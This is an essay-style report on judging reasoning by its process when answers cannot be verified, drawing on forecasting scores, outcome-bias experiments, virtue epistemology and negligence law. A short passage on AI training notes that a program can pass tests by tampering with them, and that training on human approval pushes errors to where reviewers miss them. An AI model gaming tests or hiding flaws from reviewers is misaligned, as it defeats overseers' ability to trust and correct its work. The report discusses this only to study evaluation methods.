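# Assessing reasoning by its process when the answers cannot be checked

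## Why anyone would grade reasoning instead of answers

Outcome grading scores a piece of reasoning by whether the final answer is right or the result good. Process grading scores how the reasoner reached the answer, without using knowledge of whether it is right. Judges who have an answer key tend to rely on it, since a correct answer is quick to recognise and hard to dispute.

Nobody can look up whether a moral theory is right or what will happen in 2100, and a research argument may be too hard for the people who have to decide whether to trust it. In this report, a question is unverifiable if the judge cannot check its answer in time to grade it, for whatever reason. People still argue about such questions and act on their conclusions, so somebody has to tell the better arguments from the worse ones, and the obvious thing to try is grading the reasoning process.

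### Why an answer may be out of reach

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Most of ethics qualifies, as do free will and consciousness. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, doesn't qualify, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. Many topics include both kinds of question. For example, mathematics can settle whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, but which requirements the system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

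Questions about what would have happened also have answers that cannot be checked. For example, we cannot observe how a war would have gone under a different general. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to forecast "unanswerable questions". According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, they had in mind conditionals and counterfactuals as well as the distant future.

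Some claims can be known even though they cannot be verified. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, claims to know that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old instead of five minutes old with a fake past. No observation could confirm either directly. If people do know such things, they must have come to know them through some way of thinking. But hardly anyone disputes these examples, and a grade would be most useful on questions where competent people disagree. On those questions, it is much less clear that anyone knows the answer.

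Other questions are answered too late to help a judge. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes forecasting threats to humanity's survival as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good short-term stand-ins for the long-run result. In science, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the aether carried light waves. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, neither of which was available to a judge marking papers on the aether in 1870.

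Sometimes finding the answer directly would be too dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very capable AI system that might behave dangerously. The direct test is to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Since nobody can do that safely, researchers run substitute tests and then have to judge how much they can conclude from the results.

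Finally, the judge may not be competent to check the answer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the job were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the points in front of them. This difficulty depends on who is judging, and it differs from vagueness. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they can't say exactly how they do it. They worry only about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement also makes systematic errors.

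These cases call for different remedies. Someone who forecasts 2100 can also forecast next year and build up a record. If a test is expensive, the judge can run it on a few randomly chosen cases, unless the test would itself be a catastrophe. A judge who isn't capable enough can look for help or a better judge. None of these remedies supplies known correct answers in ethics. Carlsmith describes evaluation in philosophy and futurism as thinking, arguing and coming to a view, without the answer ever being revealed afterwards. He thinks that gives some signal, but he rates the human record in these fields as pretty weak compared with the natural sciences, mostly because disagreement is so widespread and persistent.

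### What a process grade looks at

An outcome grade needs one thing, the answer or the result. A process grade can cover quite different things:

- whether each step follows from the ones before it
- how the reasoner handled evidence, including evidence against their view
- whether their stated confidence fits the support they offer
- how much honest effort they made
- what their habits of mind are like across many pieces of work, such as carefulness or willingness to change their mind

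The same piece of reasoning can easily differ in the quality of its steps, its effort and its handling of evidence. Suppose an analyst studies a single biased source for months and draws only valid inferences from it. The steps and the effort are excellent but the handling of evidence is poor, so any overall grade depends on how the judge weighs these qualities.

Carlsmith makes a similar distinction but draws the line slightly differently. A reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by examining the book, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking into who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation. He would count checking an argument on the page as output-focused. In the sense used above, it is process grading as long as the judge doesn't rely on knowing that the conclusion is true. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but an author can write a polished argument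 for a view they reached some other way, and an author with a good reputation can still make mistakes. Carlsmith adds that people who evaluate a human colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system.

Real evaluations often mix the two. The *AI Philosophy Competition* asks entrants for essays written mainly by AI and a report on how they produced each one. A committee of philosophers will read the essays.

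Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions, but allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning. If the conclusion is that the Earth is flat, something must have gone badly wrong. That's fair, but it is partly grading the outcome, and it works because we know the shape of the Earth. A judge who marks down a moral argument because its conclusion is shocking is grading it against their own opinion.

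The quality of reasoning also doesn't always match the correctness of its answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as separate yes-or-no variables, which gives four combinations. A schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Good reasoning with a wrong answer is rare in mathematics, because a valid derivation from true premises can't reach a false conclusion (though someone can still miscopy the last line). It is common in reasoning under uncertainty.

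### When a known outcome misleads

If an event's true chance is 70%, a careful forecaster works this out and says 70%, while a careless one says 95%. Forecasting researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Careful (70%) | Careless (95%) |
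|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Event does not happen (30% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

So the careless forecaster gets a much better score seven times in ten, and the careful forecaster does better only in expectation. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. For the careless forecaster, this penalty is 0.25², or 0.0625, which is the gap between the two expected scores.

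Outcomes are a much better guide when there are more questions. Suppose the two forecasters face ten independent events, each with a true chance of 70%, and repeat their forecasts for each. The careless forecaster leads only if at most one event fails to happen, which has a probability of about 15%. With fifty events, the careless forecaster's chance of leading is about 2%. Judging forecasters by outcomes therefore works well over a long run of similar judgements, but poorly for a single one, and we rarely have a long run when the questions are unverifiable.

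People overreact to single outcomes even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. In one case, a man of 55 has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

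Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was large, about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the physician or the patient made the decision. Participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count still showed a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is quite uncertain (0.21 to 1.08).

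Outcomes are still relevant. The experiments supplied every relevant probability, but real judges seldom know that much. Baron and Hershey say that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows little about what the decision-maker knew, especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about it. Grading a process requires seeing it, so if the person under review controls what the judge sees, the outcome may be more reliable evidence, even though it is crude.

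### Measuring and aiming

People can use a score as a measure, to learn something about the work, or as a target, by rewarding the person or system under review for raising it. A score that works well as a measure may work badly as a target.

Suppose an editor notices that careful reports usually discuss more objections than careless ones. The number of objections is then a rough but usable measure of care. If the editor starts paying per objection, writers will add more of them, and many will be padding. The count will then be a worse measure of care because writers are trying to raise it.

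Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem with training AI systems on human approval. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, because those lower approval, but it doesn't penalize the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and the work can appear to improve while this happens.

Outcome grades have this problem too, since a program can pass its tests by tampering with them. But some outcome scores, such as the Brier score, are quite safe to aim at. In the formula above, a forecaster controls only *q*, and the expected score is best when *q* equals *p*, so the best strategy is to report an honest probability. This holds only if payment depends on the score itself rather than on rank. If a prize goes to whoever scores best on the single 70% event, a forecaster who says 95% beats the honest one seven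 times in ten. Anyone who wants to reward good process would like a score as safe as the Brier score, but would have to build it without the term for what actually happened.

### The terms from AI training

Much of the recent work on process grading concerns language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model takes in text and gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text.

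Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and can then train it further by reinforcement learning. Each answer the model produces gets a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-reward text becomes more likely. The reward may come from a fixed rule, such as a check against the known answer, or from another model that predicts how good a person would think the answer is. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards by where they fall in the response. An outcome-level reward is zero at every token except the last, where a single number covers the whole response, so it is unclear which steps deserved the credit. A step-level reward puts a number at the end of each step.

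The steps to be graded are in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text that many models write before their final answer. A judge can read it like a student's working, but it may not show how the model arrived at the answer.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that nearly all tests of groups of models reasoning together have solutions that someone can verify, and that the training method behind current gains in reasoning also depends on verifiable solutions. That method works well for mathematics and programming but not for ethics or long-range forecasting, which is one reason some researchers want to reward the reasoning process instead. The research organisation Ought argues for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research among the tasks it has in mind.

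Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge assess the work of a more capable system. The judge might split a long argument into parts small enough to check, or listen to two AI systems debate it. These methods address the judge's lack of competence, but they don't supply an answer to check against when a question can't be resolved.

### What is missing

We can say the careful forecaster's method was better because the example stipulates that the true chance was 70%. In the heart case, the experimenters supplied the 8%. Even without such figures, fifty resolved forecasts would have been enough to identify the better forecaster, but someone judging moral arguments has neither a known correct figure nor a record of results.

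When answers can't be checked, it is unclear what shows that a method of reasoning is good. Good reasoning may be recognisable on its own terms, but philosophers disagree about whether a trait such as open-mindedness has to lead reliably to truth to count as an intellectual virtue, or whether it can be valuable for other reasons, such as the motive behind it. Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic about grading philosophy by competence, concedes that the ideal Kantian, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce. If there is a right answer between them, at least one of them has missed it despite earning a perfect grade.

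## Whether intellectual virtues aim at truth or at justified belief

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Most epistemologists ask about beliefs one at a time, for example whether someone is justified in believing that it will rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, virtue epistemologists instead explain what makes a belief good or bad by the qualities of the person who formed it, such as hastiness or excellent eyesight. An intellectual virtue is a quality that makes someone an excellent thinker. Open-mindedness, carefulness and intellectual courage are standard examples, while dogmatism and gullibility are standard vices.

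Anyone who grades reasoning by its process relies on some list of intellectual virtues, so it matters why a trait belongs on the list. Open-mindedness may be a virtue because open-minded people end up with more true beliefs. If so, a judge who rewards it on a question whose answer can't be checked is assuming that it helps there too. But if open-mindedness is good for a reason that doesn't depend on results, the judge may not need to know the results.

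### Reliabilists and responsibilists

Virtue reliabilists hold that a quality is an intellectual virtue because it reliably leads to truth. Sosa, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, defines a virtue as a competence that would make someone mostly right about a certain field of propositions in certain conditions. Good eyesight is a virtue by this definition because it makes people mostly right about the shapes and colours of medium-sized objects in daylight at arm's length. Memory and skill at deduction are virtues too. Since the definition ties each virtue to a field and to conditions, someone who has a virtue for judging colours in daylight may have none for judging them at night, let alone for judging moral theories.

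John Greco, another reliabilist, separates two kinds of justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, he considers a belief subjectively justified if it comes from the dispositions a person shows when trying to believe the truth, and objectively justified if it comes from abilities that actually lead to truth. Knowledge requires both, and the person must also have reached the truth because of those abilities.

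Virtue responsibilists think of intellectual virtues as the character traits of a responsible inquirer. Lorraine Code (1987) makes epistemic responsibility the chief virtue and thinks the others, such as honesty and open-mindedness, grow out of it. For James Montmarquet (1993) the chief virtue is conscientiousness, the desire to reach truth and avoid error. He doesn't think this desire is enough, because a fanatic can have it too. He adds three groups of virtues to regulate it:

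- impartiality, which includes willingness to learn from others and a lively sense that one may be wrong
- sobriety, which restrains an enthusiast from accepting exciting ideas that go beyond the evidence
- courage, which includes examining alternatives to popular beliefs and persevering against opposition

Linda Zagzebski (1996) also thinks of virtues as character traits, but she requires success as well as a motive. An open-minded person wants the truth, and so wants to consider other people's views on their merits. Zagzebski says that to have the virtue, the person must also reliably succeed in both aims.

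The two camps therefore don't divide neatly over truth, and they also overlap on which qualities to count as virtues. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that reliabilists ought to include character traits, because discoveries in science, history or philosophy usually owe more to persistence and thoroughness than to good eyesight. Jason Baehr goes further, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inquiring Mind*, claiming that in fields such as history, philosophy and morality, people can reach the truth reliably only through virtuous personal effort. A reliabilist can agree. The disagreement that matters for grading is whether a trait would still be a virtue if it didn't lead to truth.

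Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's competence, and apt if it hits because of that competence. An outcome grade measures accuracy, and a process grade tries to measure adroitness. But Sosa defines competence as a disposition that would make success very likely in normal conditions. We can recognise a competent archer's technique because we have seen where such shots land, but we can't recognise competence in moral theorising this way because nobody has been able to check which moral theories are true.

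### The demon argument

Modern epistemologists test reliabilism with Descartes's imagined evil demon, which deceives a thinker about everything. Sosa asks us to imagine twins who have exactly our experiences and thoughts, but whose surroundings are so misleading that their reasoning only takes them deeper into error. Their beliefs are false, but it seems very implausible that we are justified and they are not. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee state a principle that fits this reaction: any two people who are exactly alike mentally are equally justified in what they believe.

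Montmarquet turned the demon on the virtues themselves. Madison, in *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?*, tells Montmarquet's story of Galileo and an imaginary brother, Schmalileo, who is lazy and incurious. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a trait is a virtue only if it leads reliably to truth in the world where people exercise it.
2. A demon arranges things so that Galileo's open-mindedness, insight and courage give him false beliefs, while Schmalileo's dogmatism, gullibility and laziness always give him true ones.
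3. It follows that Galileo's traits are not virtues.
4. But that is absurd, because Galileo is still an excellent thinker.
5. So a trait doesn't have to lead reliably to truth to be a virtue.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first or the fourth step. The fourth is an intuition about a very strange case. It appeals partly because Galileo weighs the same evidence with the same care in the demon's world, and the demon changes only what lies outside him.

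Reliable success doesn't seem to be enough for good thinking either. Sosa discusses a reliable clairvoyant who believes the President is in New York despite plenty of ordinary evidence against it. The clairvoyant seems unjustified in believing this. Similarly, Schmalileo is right every time but has no good reason to think so. A reliabilist who holds that reliability is enough for virtue would have to call Schmalileo's dogmatism and gullibility virtues.

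Montmarquet also argues, without using the demon, that Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galileo, Newton and Einstein seem about equally virtuous as thinkers, though they weren't equally successful at reaching the truth. This argument is closer to the situation of a real judge, but easier to answer. A reliabilist can say that a reliable thinker is still sometimes wrong, and that Ptolemy's mistake about the Earth's place in the heavens is little evidence of how often he was right. That reply isn't available in the demon case, where Galileo is wrong about everything.

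One simple response is that only the actual world matters. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Virtue Epistemology*, explains that on a virtue approach we get knowledge by actually having the virtues, even if we would not have them in a world with a demon. This is a good answer to a sceptic who says we can't know anything because a demon is possible, but it doesn't resolve Galileo's case, because it accepts that he would have no virtues in the demon's world.

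### Normal worlds, and whose beliefs define them

Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of reliabilism about justification, tried to keep justification tied to truth while still counting the deceived thinker's beliefs as justified. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he proposed judging a way of forming beliefs by how well it works in "normal worlds", which are worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Careful observation leads to truth in such worlds and gullibility doesn't, so Galileo's beliefs are justified even when a demon deceives him, while Schmalileo gets no credit for his run of luck.

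Kvanvig objected by asking whose beliefs define a normal world, a question that is hard to answer well. If each thinker's own beliefs do, then someone convinced that dreams reveal the future has their dream-reading tested in worlds where dreams do reveal the future, and it passes. If our beliefs define normality for everyone, the dream-reader fails. But then we are judging other people by a picture of the world that could be wrong, and methods that suit our picture would pass even if they led everyone to false beliefs.

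Goldman dropped the idea within two years. Sosa's approach also refers to normal conditions, and Madison reports his comparison with a car, which can be reliable even though it won't start underwater. Sosa adds that "normal" doesn't just mean statistically common, but Madison notes that it is hard to say precisely what it does mean. (Reliabilists also face the generality problem of how broadly to describe a method before asking how often it succeeds.) We can judge cars and eyesight without defining "normal" because we have watched them work and fail. For a judge of arguments about ethics or the year 2100, deciding whether conditions are normal means deciding whether human reasoning works on such questions at all, which is what the judge wanted to find out.

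### Virtues that don't depend on results

In Montmarquet's own account, the virtues aim at truth but do not have to reach it. He says a trait is a virtue if a person who desires truth would want to have it. Galileo's traits meet this condition whatever the demon does.

But someone who desires truth presumably wants to be open-minded because they expect it to help them find truth. So Montmarquet's view still refers to truth-conduciveness, as judged by someone who cares about truth. People who care equally about truth can have very different ideas of what leads to it, so we can again ask whose ideas count.

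Casey Swank separates the virtues from their results more completely, by treating them as valuable in themselves. In his view, an intellectual vice is a trait that is part of what it is to be unreasonable, and this makes it bad in a specifically intellectual way, whether or not it does any harm. Galileo's open-mindedness is likewise good in itself. This view easily gives the right verdict about the demon, but it makes disagreements about what is reasonable hard to settle. If one judge admires bold conjecture and another admires caution, they can't appeal to which trait leads to more truth, and it isn't obvious what else they could appeal to.

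Madison doubts that even a desire for truth is necessary for open-mindedness to be a virtue. He imagines two people who hold their beliefs critically and give proper weight to counter-evidence. One is trying to believe what is true, and the other has no motive either way. Madison thinks it is wrong to call open-mindedness a virtue only in the first person, although he allows that the first may be more virtuous. If he is right, reasoning is easier to judge, because judges can see how someone treats counter-evidence much more easily than they can see why. But a person with no interest in truth might not keep weighing evidence properly once it became tedious or embarrassing.

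### Kvanvig's proposal

In *The Intellectual Virtues and the Life of the Mind* (1992), Kvanvig connects virtue with justified belief instead of true belief. Driver's (1993) review of the book sets out Kvanvig's three conditions for a trait to be an intellectual virtue. First, the trait must belong to a set of traits, none of them redundant, that together would dispose a person who had them all towards warranted belief. Second, it must matter to thinking, which excludes traits such as having fingernails. Third, it must be notable for the kind of creature that has it, so that having it is better than normal.

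Kvanvig defines virtues through a whole set of traits because a single trait can serve other ends. His example is a person who is methodical only to defend the party line. This person aims at neither truth nor justified belief, but Kvanvig still finds the methodicalness intellectually admirable. It is a virtue because of what it contributes alongside the other traits. A judge who marks only for methodicalness will therefore reward the party's defender as much as an honest scholar.

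In the demon case, we can read "warranted" as subjectively justified. A belief is subjectively justified if its holder did what seemed to them the best way to reach the truth. The deceived Galileo is still trying to reach the truth, and he is doing it as well as anyone in his position could. His beliefs remain subjectively justified even if the demon makes them false, so on this reading his traits are still virtues. Schmalileo's traits are not virtues, because he never tried to reach the truth. This reading makes sense of the intuition in the fourth step of the argument without denying that Galileo aims at truth.

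Much of Kvanvig's book, however, argues against explaining justification or knowledge through the virtues. Driver reports two of his reasons, that small children have justified beliefs before they have developed any virtues and that a person with poor perception can still come to know something on a particular occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about adults. If the lights go out while you are working at night, you know it at once, without relying on your intellectual character.

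Kvanvig also doesn't think that the virtues matter only because they produce justified beliefs. According to the publisher's summary of his book, they matter for what they indicate about the person who has them, rather than about that person's beliefs. Driver reports that Kvanvig treats having and displaying the virtues as a separate part of an ideal intellectual life. So he uses justified belief to say which traits are virtues, but he thinks they also have value of their own, which brings him close to Swank.

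Driver thinks the third part of the definition is too strict, since intellectual honesty would still be a virtue if it were the norm among humans. She also thinks the definition is too broad, because it would count an unusually dexterous thumb as an intellectual virtue if the thumb could help a scientist run creative experiments. Her most important point for grading is that we have to know what a warranted belief is before we can find out whether someone is disposed towards it. If she is right, a judge who assesses the arguer's character still has to work out what makes a particular argument good.

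### Defending the link to truth

Young replies that the demon argument casts doubt on our list of virtues, not on the link between virtue and truth. When doctors discover that a drug does nothing, they stop counting it as an effective treatment rather than conclude that effective treatments needn't work. In the same way, people who discovered that open-mindedness had always led them into error ought to cross it off the list. On this view, the third step of the argument only sounds absurd because we wrote our list assuming that we don't live in the demon's world.

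Zagzebski similarly argues that if we found that open-mindedness didn't lead to truth, we would stop considering it a virtue rather than conclude that virtues needn't lead to truth. This fits her view that a virtue requires reliable success as well as a good motive.

Madison answers that Zagzebski draws a conclusion about what virtues are from premises about what we would believe. If we got misleading evidence that open-mindedness doesn't lead to truth, we might stop considering it a virtue, but we would be mistaken, even by a reliabilist's standards. He also describes a woman who has been open-minded, courageous and insightful all her life. When she is on her deathbed, we learn that these traits gave her systematically false beliefs throughout. Madison thinks it would be wrong to conclude that she had led a life of intellectual vice.

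The point about misleading evidence is a good objection to Zagzebski's argument, but it doesn't refute her conclusion. Someone who agrees with Young can accept that we are sometimes wrong about which traits lead to truth, and still insist that only traits that do lead to truth are virtues. The deathbed case is more troubling for them. They could say that the woman was unlucky rather than vicious, but reliabilists usually define a vice as a trait that tends to produce false beliefs, and hers did.

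I think the comparison with drugs shows where the two sides disagree. We value a drug only for its effects. We also care about the effects of a person's way of thinking, and would not recommend the woman's methods to her grandchildren once we knew what those methods led to. But we credit people for their conduct too, and hers was admirable. Young and Zagzebski are more convincing about which traits to adopt, and Montmarquet and Madison about whom to admire.

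### Open-mindedness and Alys

The same dispute arises without a demon, over whether open-mindedness helps people reach the truth. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue that it depends on the circumstances. Someone whose beliefs are already true may do better by being dogmatic, because a dogmatist won't be talked out of them. A gullible person who lives among honest people will pick up plenty of truths.

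Kwong (2017), in *Is Open-Mindedness Conducive to Truth?*, replies that such critics misunderstand open-mindedness, which is more than a readiness to take in other views. As Madison summarises Kwong's account, an open-minded person knows their own biases, considers opposing views seriously and can tell when a question is worth reopening. These safeguards protect true beliefs as well as removing false ones. Kwong concludes that open-mindedness leads to truth in both friendly and unfriendly environments, whatever the person initially believed.

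Madison accepts the richer description but not the conclusion. His example is Alys, who is learning Welsh and wonders whether any community outside Wales speaks it natively. Her mischievous teacher tells her that none does, apart from perhaps a few places on the English border. She believes him because she has no prejudice about the question, a Welsh teacher ought to know, and she has no reason to check. But the belief is false, because there are native speakers in Y Wladfa, the Welsh settlement in Patagonia. If everyone and everything around her misleads her in the same way, she could stay open-minded all her life and never find out.

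Madison concludes that open-mindedness produces and preserves rational beliefs. Whether these beliefs are also true depends on the environment. He draws on Darrell Rowbottom's related point that a critical thinker who notices a contradiction between two of their beliefs learns that at least one is false, but may then replace it with another falsehood.

By itself, the story of Alys is a weak objection to reliabilism. Teachers are usually truthful about their subjects, and a method can be reliable even though it sometimes fails. One could reply that open-mindedness would bring Alys more truths than falsehoods over a lifetime. Madison answers by supposing that all of Alys's beliefs are like the one about Welsh. That strengthens the argument, but it also makes her environment close to the demon's world.

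But unfriendly environments do exist. *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness* collects cases in which philosophers have defended closed-mindedness, including wartime propaganda and the polluted sources of information that oppressed minorities face. We know Alys was misled because we can check who speaks Welsh in Patagonia. A judge reading an open-minded essay about the moral status of animals has no such check, and so can't tell whether the arguments in circulation are a friendly environment or a misleading one.

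Kwong's fuller definition also makes open-mindedness harder to grade. He says that people needn't reopen a belief if they are well justified in holding it and correctly think that no bad habits of thought have affected it. A judge can't tell this apart from stubbornness without deciding whether the belief was well justified.

### The diligent crank

If virtue leads to subjective justification, it is unclear what to say about someone who tries very hard by terrible standards. Imagine a man who grew up in a community that forecasts the future from number patterns in an old book. He sincerely wants the truth. He has studied the patterns for thirty years, keeps careful notes, and revises his conclusions whenever he finds a mistake in his calculations. He listens patiently to critics and weighs their objections by the rules he learned as a child. He has produced a detailed but worthless forecast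 for 2100.

His forecast is justified under the definition of subjective justification given above, because he used what seemed to him the best way to reach the truth, just as the deceived Galileo did. Most people will find this hard to accept, which suggests that the definition is missing something.

Goldman discussed a similar case in *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988). In his example, as described in UC Davis lecture notes on the theory of knowledge, a person with no scientific training uses a bad method because his culture approves of it. We don't blame him because he can't find the flaws, and Goldman thinks this is why we are tempted to call his belief justified. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "justified". A belief is strongly justified if the method behind it is good. It is weakly justified if the method is bad but the believer is blameless, because he doesn't think the method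 is unreliable and has no available way of finding out that it is.

The crank is therefore at most weakly justified, depending on what he could have found out. If he also forecasts next year's harvests, he can compare his forecasts with what happens, and he is at fault if he never does, even if he is otherwise diligent. Unverifiable questions make it easier both to be wrong and to be blameless, since someone who forecasts only for 2100 has no outcomes to check his forecasts against.

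Goldman's distinction puts the deceived Galileo in the same category as the crank, because Galileo's methods don't work in the demon's world either and he can't find this out. Sosa argues that we have more in common with a demon's victim than blamelessness. He imagines a victim whose beliefs arise at random and fit together only by sheer coincidence. This victim believes he has a splitting headache when he feels none, and that he is looking at a black lump of coal when his experience is of a white snowball. He may still meet the definition of weak justification, because he doesn't think his beliefs come from an unreliable process and can't discover that they do. But something is clearly wrong with his thinking, whereas an ordinary victim of the demon at least has beliefs that make sense given his experience.

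This suggests a way to separate Galileo from the crank without mentioning results. Galileo's evidence supports his beliefs, although it is misleading. The crank's evidence never supported his forecast, whatever he thinks. Feldman and Conee's principle is compatible with this, since it requires equal treatment only for people who are exactly alike mentally, and these two are not. So we can say that the deceived Galileo is justified and the crank is merely blameless.

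The judge then needs a standard of what evidence supports, and the crank doesn't share it. The natural reason to prefer the judge's standard is the reliabilist one, that the inferences it approves usually lead to truth and inferences from number patterns don't. The alternative is to say with Swank that some ways of thinking are simply reasonable, but the crank's community could say that about theirs.

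The table shows how the main standards treat the three thinkers, taking normal worlds to be those that fit our own general beliefs.

| What the thinker needs | Deceived Galileo | Lucky Schmalileo | Diligent crank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that is reliable in his own world | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A method that is reliable in normal worlds | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A sincere attempt to reach truth | Passes | Fails | Passes |
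| A sincere attempt and reliable success | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the standard of normal worlds gives the verdict most people want in all three cases. It also prompted the question of whose beliefs define a normal world. That question is hard to avoid, because the crank would meet the standard if his own beliefs about numbers defined a normal world.

Montmarquet could partly answer this example by appealing to his regulating virtues. Most real cranks dismiss their critics or get carried away, so they lack impartiality or sobriety. But the man in the example has as much of both as his standards allow. Montmarquet's question, though, was when people who do wrong while believing they are right can escape moral blame, and he answered that they can if their beliefs come from intellectual virtue. If the crank warns his neighbours to leave their homes because of a flood that never comes,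 whether he is to blame depends a good deal on whether he did his honest best. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, epistemologists usually mean something other than this freedom from blame when they talk about justification.

Perhaps we shouldn't expect one concept to cover both truth-conduciveness and responsibility. *Riggs on strong justification* describes Wayne Riggs's argument that if justification has to be truth-conducive, it can't also meet the demand that a justified believer be responsible. The demon's victim and the crank are cases where responsible effort or success occurs without the other.

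### What follows for a process grade

If the virtues are justification-conducive, it is proper to assess the reasoning process in itself. A judge who finds that Alys handled her evidence well has found that her belief was justified, and the news from Patagonia doesn't show that the grade was wrong. The judge still needs a defensible standard of justification, for the reason Driver gave, and has to choose between the thinker's own standards, which would give the crank full marks too, and better ones.

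If the virtues are truth-conducive, a process grade is a proxy for correctness, and the judge needs a track record showing that reasoners with high grades are right more often than those with low grades. Sosa's definition implies that the record should come from the same field and similar conditions. Such a record is easy to get for judgements about shapes and colours in daylight, but none exists for moral theories. A judge who applies a record from another field to moral theories is assuming that the same traits lead to truth in both.

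In later work, as Adeel describes it, Kvanvig argues that a true belief is no more valuable for having come from a reliable process, because the value of its truth swamps the value of the reliability. Kvanvig thinks subjective justification escapes this problem. Similarly, if a process grade measures only reliability, it adds nothing to our assessment of an answer once we know whether that answer is right, though it would still help us predict how the same reasoner will do next time. A grade for subjective justification still adds something after the answer arrives, since a forecaster who did her best deserves credit for it even if the event went the other way.

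The right kind of grade depends on the decision it is for. Someone deciding whether to blame the crank, as a court might when it asks whether a person acted in good faith, wants to know whether he tried honestly with what he had. A government deciding whether to plan around his forecast needs a reason to think it is true, and his thirty years of effort are not such a reason. A single mark that combines effort with the handling of evidence would serve both badly, since the crank could score respectably through diligence alone.

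## How law, professions and experiments judge people by their method

### Sincere effort and competent effort

In 1837 an English court had to decide whether a man who claimed to have done his honest best was still liable for the harm he caused. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire by itself, and people repeatedly warned Menlove of this over five weeks. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said he would chance it. He cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack caught fire and destroyed his neighbour's two cottages.

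The trial judge told the jury to consider whether Menlove had been as cautious as a prudent man would have been, and they found against him. His lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted in good faith and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, the lawyer said, he shouldn't have to pay for the misfortune of not being very intelligent. The argument was plausible. The lawyer pointed out that judges had recently been moving away from the prudent-man test for people who accept bills of exchange (transferable written orders to pay), and towards asking whether those people had acted honestly.

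The court refused to base liability on each person's own judgement. Chief Justice Tindal said that such a rule would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always been able to apply the standard of ordinary prudence. He also relied on the principle that people must not use their property in a way that injures other people's, and the neighbour's loss of his cottages was the same whatever Menlove's intelligence.

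A person can therefore be negligent even if their belief is subjectively justified. But a bad result alone doesn't make someone liable. Tindal accepted that a man who burns weeds near his boundary isn't liable if a sudden gust he couldn't have foreseen carries the fire next door.

Menlove is a poor example of sincere incompetence. One judge thought his remark that he would chance it showed he had his insurance in mind, so he might well have lost even under the standard his own lawyer proposed.

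### The business judgment rule

Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judge company directors mostly by how they make decisions. The law-firm article *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains that judges ask whether the directors informed themselves fully before acting and acted rationally. The judges don't second-guess a decision if the directors were independent, had no personal interest in it and took due care.

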